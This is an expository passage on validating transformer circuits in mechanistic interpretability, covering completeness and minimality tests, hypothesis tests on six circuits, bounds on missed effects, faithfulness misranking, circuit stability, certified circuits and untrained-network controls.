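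A circuit can pass the completeness test perfectly and still leave out components that matter, because the test never replaces only some of the components outside the circuit. Suppose the score is A + B − D, where each term is 1 when its component is in place and 0 when it is replaced, and the proposed circuit is A. The circuit and the full model both score 1, and both score 0 without A, so the circuit passes for every K. Yet removing B alone lowers the full model's score by 1.

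A circuit of 26 heads also has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only a sample. A test can reveal a backup for a group of heads only if K contains the whole group. If each head is included in K independently with probability 1/2, K contains all three name movers in one subset out of 8, but all of a group of ten in only one out of 1,024. Finding no gap in 300 random subsets shows, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of subsets have one, so the group of ten could still have a backup. Removing groups of heads with the same function is a better use of the runs.

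Minimality can conflict with completeness. The complete circuit for the OR rule is A and B together, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so a simple minimality test would discard one of them. Wang and colleagues avoided this by accepting a component if removing it matters after some other subset K has been removed. B passes because removing it matters once A is gone.

### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

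These checks produce numbers without a standard for judging them. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three of the ideas into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's score should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
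- **Minimality:** removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those paths.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from programs with Tracr and four that researchers had found by hand. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

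| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, computing a proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year in a span | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the test found no convincing evidence against the circuit, which can happen because the test is too weak. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

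Failures also need careful interpretation. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. It therefore fails a circuit that always scores slightly lower than the model but passes one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. The independence test can fail a circuit even when removing it destroys the behavior, because the small scores that remain may still rise and fall with the full model's. This can happen if, for example, both depend on how common a name is.

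The minimality test gave the most practical result. About half of the 235 edges in the year-span circuit, and about 20% of the 963 edges in the IOI circuit, could be removed without reducing faithfulness. As more edges were removed from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness rose at some points and fell at others, which Shi and colleagues attribute to mechanisms such as the negative name movers.

They also ran two easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and year-span circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. These circuits are clearly not arbitrary sets of edges, but a circuit can pass both tests and still be missing important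 parts.

In the necessity comparison for the IOI and year-span circuits, removing all of the model's edges did less damage than removing only the circuit's edges. This matches the finding for attention heads, where removing all 144 lowers the logit difference by less than removing the 26 in the circuit. The pattern appeared when the removed parts were replaced with values from matched prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. A larger fall in the score therefore doesn't always mean that a set contains more of the mechanism.

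The two Tracr circuits show that a correct circuit can pass all three tests, but they provide little evidence about omitted backups. In 99 of 129 Tracr models, a component's effect does not depend on the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually add. Even in the other 30 models, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

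### Four grades of minimality

"Minimal" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades, using a toy network with two binary inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>. Its six components compute

x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>1</sub> XOR x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>1</sub> XOR x<sub>2</sub>, and 0.

The network combines all six by XOR. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the output is x<sub>2</sub>. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it gives the right output for every input.

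| Grade | Requirement | Example in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the members breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single member breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of members breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit is faithful | Component 1 |

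Components 2 and 3 cancel each other, so they can be removed together from the set of components 1, 2 and 3. Removing one component at a time misses this and makes the set look minimal. The last two rows also show that a minimal circuit need not be unique, since component 1 alone and the pair of 2 and 4 both compute the output exactly but share no components.

Many search methods go through the components once and drop each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that the result is subset-minimal if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never breaks a faithful circuit. Opposing components violate this condition, and the uneven results for the IOI circuit suggest that it doesn't hold there. When faithfulness isn't monotonic, the search can stop at a set like components 1, 2 and 3.

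Their theory also explains why small circuits leave out backups. A blocking set is a group of components whose replacement makes every possible circuit fail. When faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit contains at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Under OR, the smallest blocking set is A and B together, so a minimal circuit needs only one of them and leaves out the other.

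### Bounding the effects of missed components

Measuring every unlisted component exactly may take too many runs. Kramár and colleagues propose a way to limit how large a missed effect could be, using random subsets:

1. Put each component into a set with a small probability p, choose a prompt pair at random, patch the whole set, and record the effect on the score.
2. Repeat this many times.
3. For each unlisted component, take the average effect in runs that patched it and subtract the average in runs that did not. Call the difference Δ and its standard error s.
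4. Find the smallest threshold θ at which the data reject, for every unlisted component, the hypothesis that its true effect is θ or larger.

The null hypothesis is the reverse of the usual one, since the researcher wants to reject the presence of an effect. With many runs, the 95% bound is approximately

θ = the largest value of |Δ| + 1.645s among the unlisted components.

If the component with the largest value has Δ = 0.03 and s = 0.02, the bound is 0.063. With four times as many runs, s falls to 0.01, and the bound for the same Δ is 0.046.

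The test needs no correction for the number of components. The conclusion that no large effect remains can be wrong only if the test rejects the hypothesis of a large effect for a component that has one. This happens at most 5% of the time, however many other components are tested.

Kramár and colleagues tried the method on components outside their top 1,024. The bound reflected a large remaining effect after a moderate number of samples, and kept falling with more samples when there was no such effect. The method takes the least compute per prompt pair when the researcher wants an average over many pairs, because each run can use a different pair.

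The bound assumes that the effect of patching a set is approximately the sum of its members' single effects, and that the measured effects are roughly normal. When components interact, Δ averages a component's effect over slightly damaged versions of the model. For small p, this average stays close to the component's single effect. It is 1 − p instead of 1 under AND, and p instead of 0 under OR.

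With p = 0.01, both OR components would therefore be classified as unimportant, although removing both eliminates the behavior. The bound is still accurate because it concerns the effect of patching each component alone. A bound of 0.1 could correctly hold for backup head 10.2, even though that head matters much more once the name movers are removed. Effects of opposite sign on different prompts can also cancel in Δ.

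A researcher could look for backup components by repeating the procedure with the proposed circuit replaced in every run. The new bound would apply to effects in the model without the circuit, and it would hold only if the contributions were roughly additive in that state too.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

The checks so far compare a circuit with the model or with random circuits. Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between two plausible circuits, but this does not always identify the better one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured faithfulness by how close a circuit's output distribution was to the full model's. They then tested each circuit on 100 new prompts, mostly by measuring how often it gave the same answer as the full model. They call it misranking when the more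 faithful circuit does worse on the new prompts.

For circuits that EAP-IG found on four language-model tasks, ranking by faithfulness put 24.4% of pairs in the wrong order when activations were replaced with those from other prompts, and 46.2% when they were replaced with averages. Choosing the order at random would get at most half of the pairs wrong.

Most of these errors made little difference. On average, the chosen circuit matched the model on 1.10 percentage points fewer new prompts in the first case and 1.54 points fewer in the second. EAP-IG's circuits already agreed with the model on about 98% of IOI prompts, so many pairs were nearly tied. The behavioral test also runs each circuit with replaced activations, so it doesn't directly measure the mechanism either.

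Zero replacement led to more serious errors. Geng and colleagues made small and large edits to the published year-span circuit and compared the edited versions in pairs. With zero replacement, faithfulness misranked 53.4% of these pairs, and the circuits it ranked higher did 25.5 points worse on average. Changing the formula for faithfulness did not reliably fix the problem. Among the automatically discovered circuits for the four tasks, three different faithfulness scores all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

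Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, and the new inputs may happen to disrupt one circuit less than another. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored normal activations on some of the excluded connections. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough. But they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and close rankings are easy to reverse, so the 96% does not measure how many misrankings context distortion causes in general.

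The study also shows that a minimality test establishes little by itself. The docstring circuit passed, but on new prompts it matched the model's answer only 34% of the time.

### How much circuits change with the prompts

All of these tests take a circuit as given. Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuit depends on the sample of prompts used to find it. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter Llama models, using three tasks. For each pair of circuits, they divided the number of edges in both by the number in at least one.

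| Change in the data | Average overlap | Approximate shared edges between two circuits of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 72 |
| Generating a new dataset for the same task | 0.790 | 88 |
| Rephrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 89 |

The instability starts with variation in each edge's effect across prompts. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with gradients, it often exceeded the mean. An average over 100 prompts would then have a standard error of about 5% of the mean with exact patching and often more than 10% with gradient estimates, which is enough to reorder edges near the cutoff.

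The choice of method changed the circuits even more. In one Llama model, some pairs of settings for the IOI task produced circuits with almost no edges in common. But those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on about 70% or more of prompts. Disagreement between circuits that fail this often shows that the procedure is unreliable for circuits that small, not that the model has several equally good circuits.

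Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. The average in their resampling experiment is far below 0.8.

### Different circuits that compute the same thing

Low overlap between circuits does not prove that they work differently. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which a model copies a word from earlier in a meaningless sequence. They used words that ranged from rare to common in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different edges.

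The differences had no reliable effect on what the circuits did. Edges found only with words of one frequency also helped with words of other frequencies. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits from repeated runs at the same frequency differed too.

As a control, Makou and colleagues trained small models to switch between two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. Their tests detected this difference, so a complete inability to detect differences is unlikely to explain the negative result for word frequency. But the tests could have missed small differences, or differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

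Redundant edges would explain both the instability and the similar performance, since slight changes in the data can change which of two interchangeable edges a search keeps. This supports the claim that the circuits express one mechanism. It also means that each circuit is probably incomplete, omitting edges that could replace those it keeps. Keeping only the edges that appear in most runs gives a stable core, but it may discard both edges of an interchangeable pair.

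A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how the researcher runs it. If an attention head sends its output along 100 connections and the circuit includes only one of them, source-level evaluation keeps all 100, while edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected one. Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A claim that specific edges are sufficient therefore needs edge-level evaluation.

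### What certified circuits guarantee

Two methods from February 2026 replace some of these empirical checks with proofs. *Certified Circuits* guarantees stability when the dataset changes slightly. It runs a circuit-finding method 1,000 times, each time after deleting a random part of the dataset. It certifies a component as a member of the circuit if the method selects it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and as a non-member if the method leaves it out in more than a fraction τ. It leaves the rest uncertified and excludes them from the circuit.

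If each example has a probability d of deletion, the certified decisions stay the same for any r additions, removals or substitutions of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down.

With τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, r is 1. Deleting 99% of the data each time (d = 0.99) raises r to 59 but leaves the underlying method with very few examples. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit was as accurate as the best ordinary EAP-IG circuit but used 12.9% of the model's edges instead of 30%.

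The guarantee covers whether a component belongs on the list the underlying method produces, but the list itself may be wrong. If the method always misses a backup component, the procedure will certify that component as a non-member. If the method picks one of two interchangeable components at random, each appears in about half the runs, and the certified circuit contains neither. *Certified Circuits* warns against treating certified explanations as complete accounts of a model's behavior.

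Hadad and colleagues certify a form of sufficiency by proving that the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the model's for every input in a continuous region around the test inputs. Ordinary tests check only a finite number of inputs. The proof can also cover every replacement activation that arises from such a region. On a network that recognizes handwritten digits, only 19.2% of circuits found by ordinary sampling met the standard for inputs. All the certified circuits met it, but they were about a quarter larger, and each took about ten minutes to find, compared with a third of a second for sampling. The experiments used only small image models, and current verification tools cannot handle large language models.

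### Structure in untrained networks

A convincing circuit could also be an artifact of the method used to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that feature attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized neural networks.

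A direct control is to repeat the whole analysis, including the interpretation of each component, on an untrained copy of the model. This tests whether the method produces a convincing explanation even when training has produced no mechanism. Comparing the selected set with random circuits in the trained model tests something different, which is whether this particular set is special. Normalized faithfulness can be misleading in the untrained copy because its denominator, the difference between the clean and altered scores, is close to zero when the model cannot do the task. It is safer to compare the raw scores.

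### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "This component contributes" | An effect above a stated minimum on new prompts, with a description of which other components were in place | Whether the component matters in other contexts |
| "This set is necessary" | Replacing the set removes the behavior on new prompts, while replacing random sets of the same size does not | Whether every member matters, and whether the set can produce the behavior alone |
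| "This set is sufficient" | The behavior survives when the researcher replaces everything outside the set, with edge-level evaluation for claims about edges and more than one kind of replacement | Whether components outside the set can also produce the behavior |
| "This is the complete circuit" | Evidence of sufficiency and necessity, the same response as the full model to further removals (including whole functional groups), a bound on missed effects both with the circuit in place and without it, a minimality test that allows for backups, and similar results from resampled prompts | Interactions and kinds of prompt that nobody has tested |
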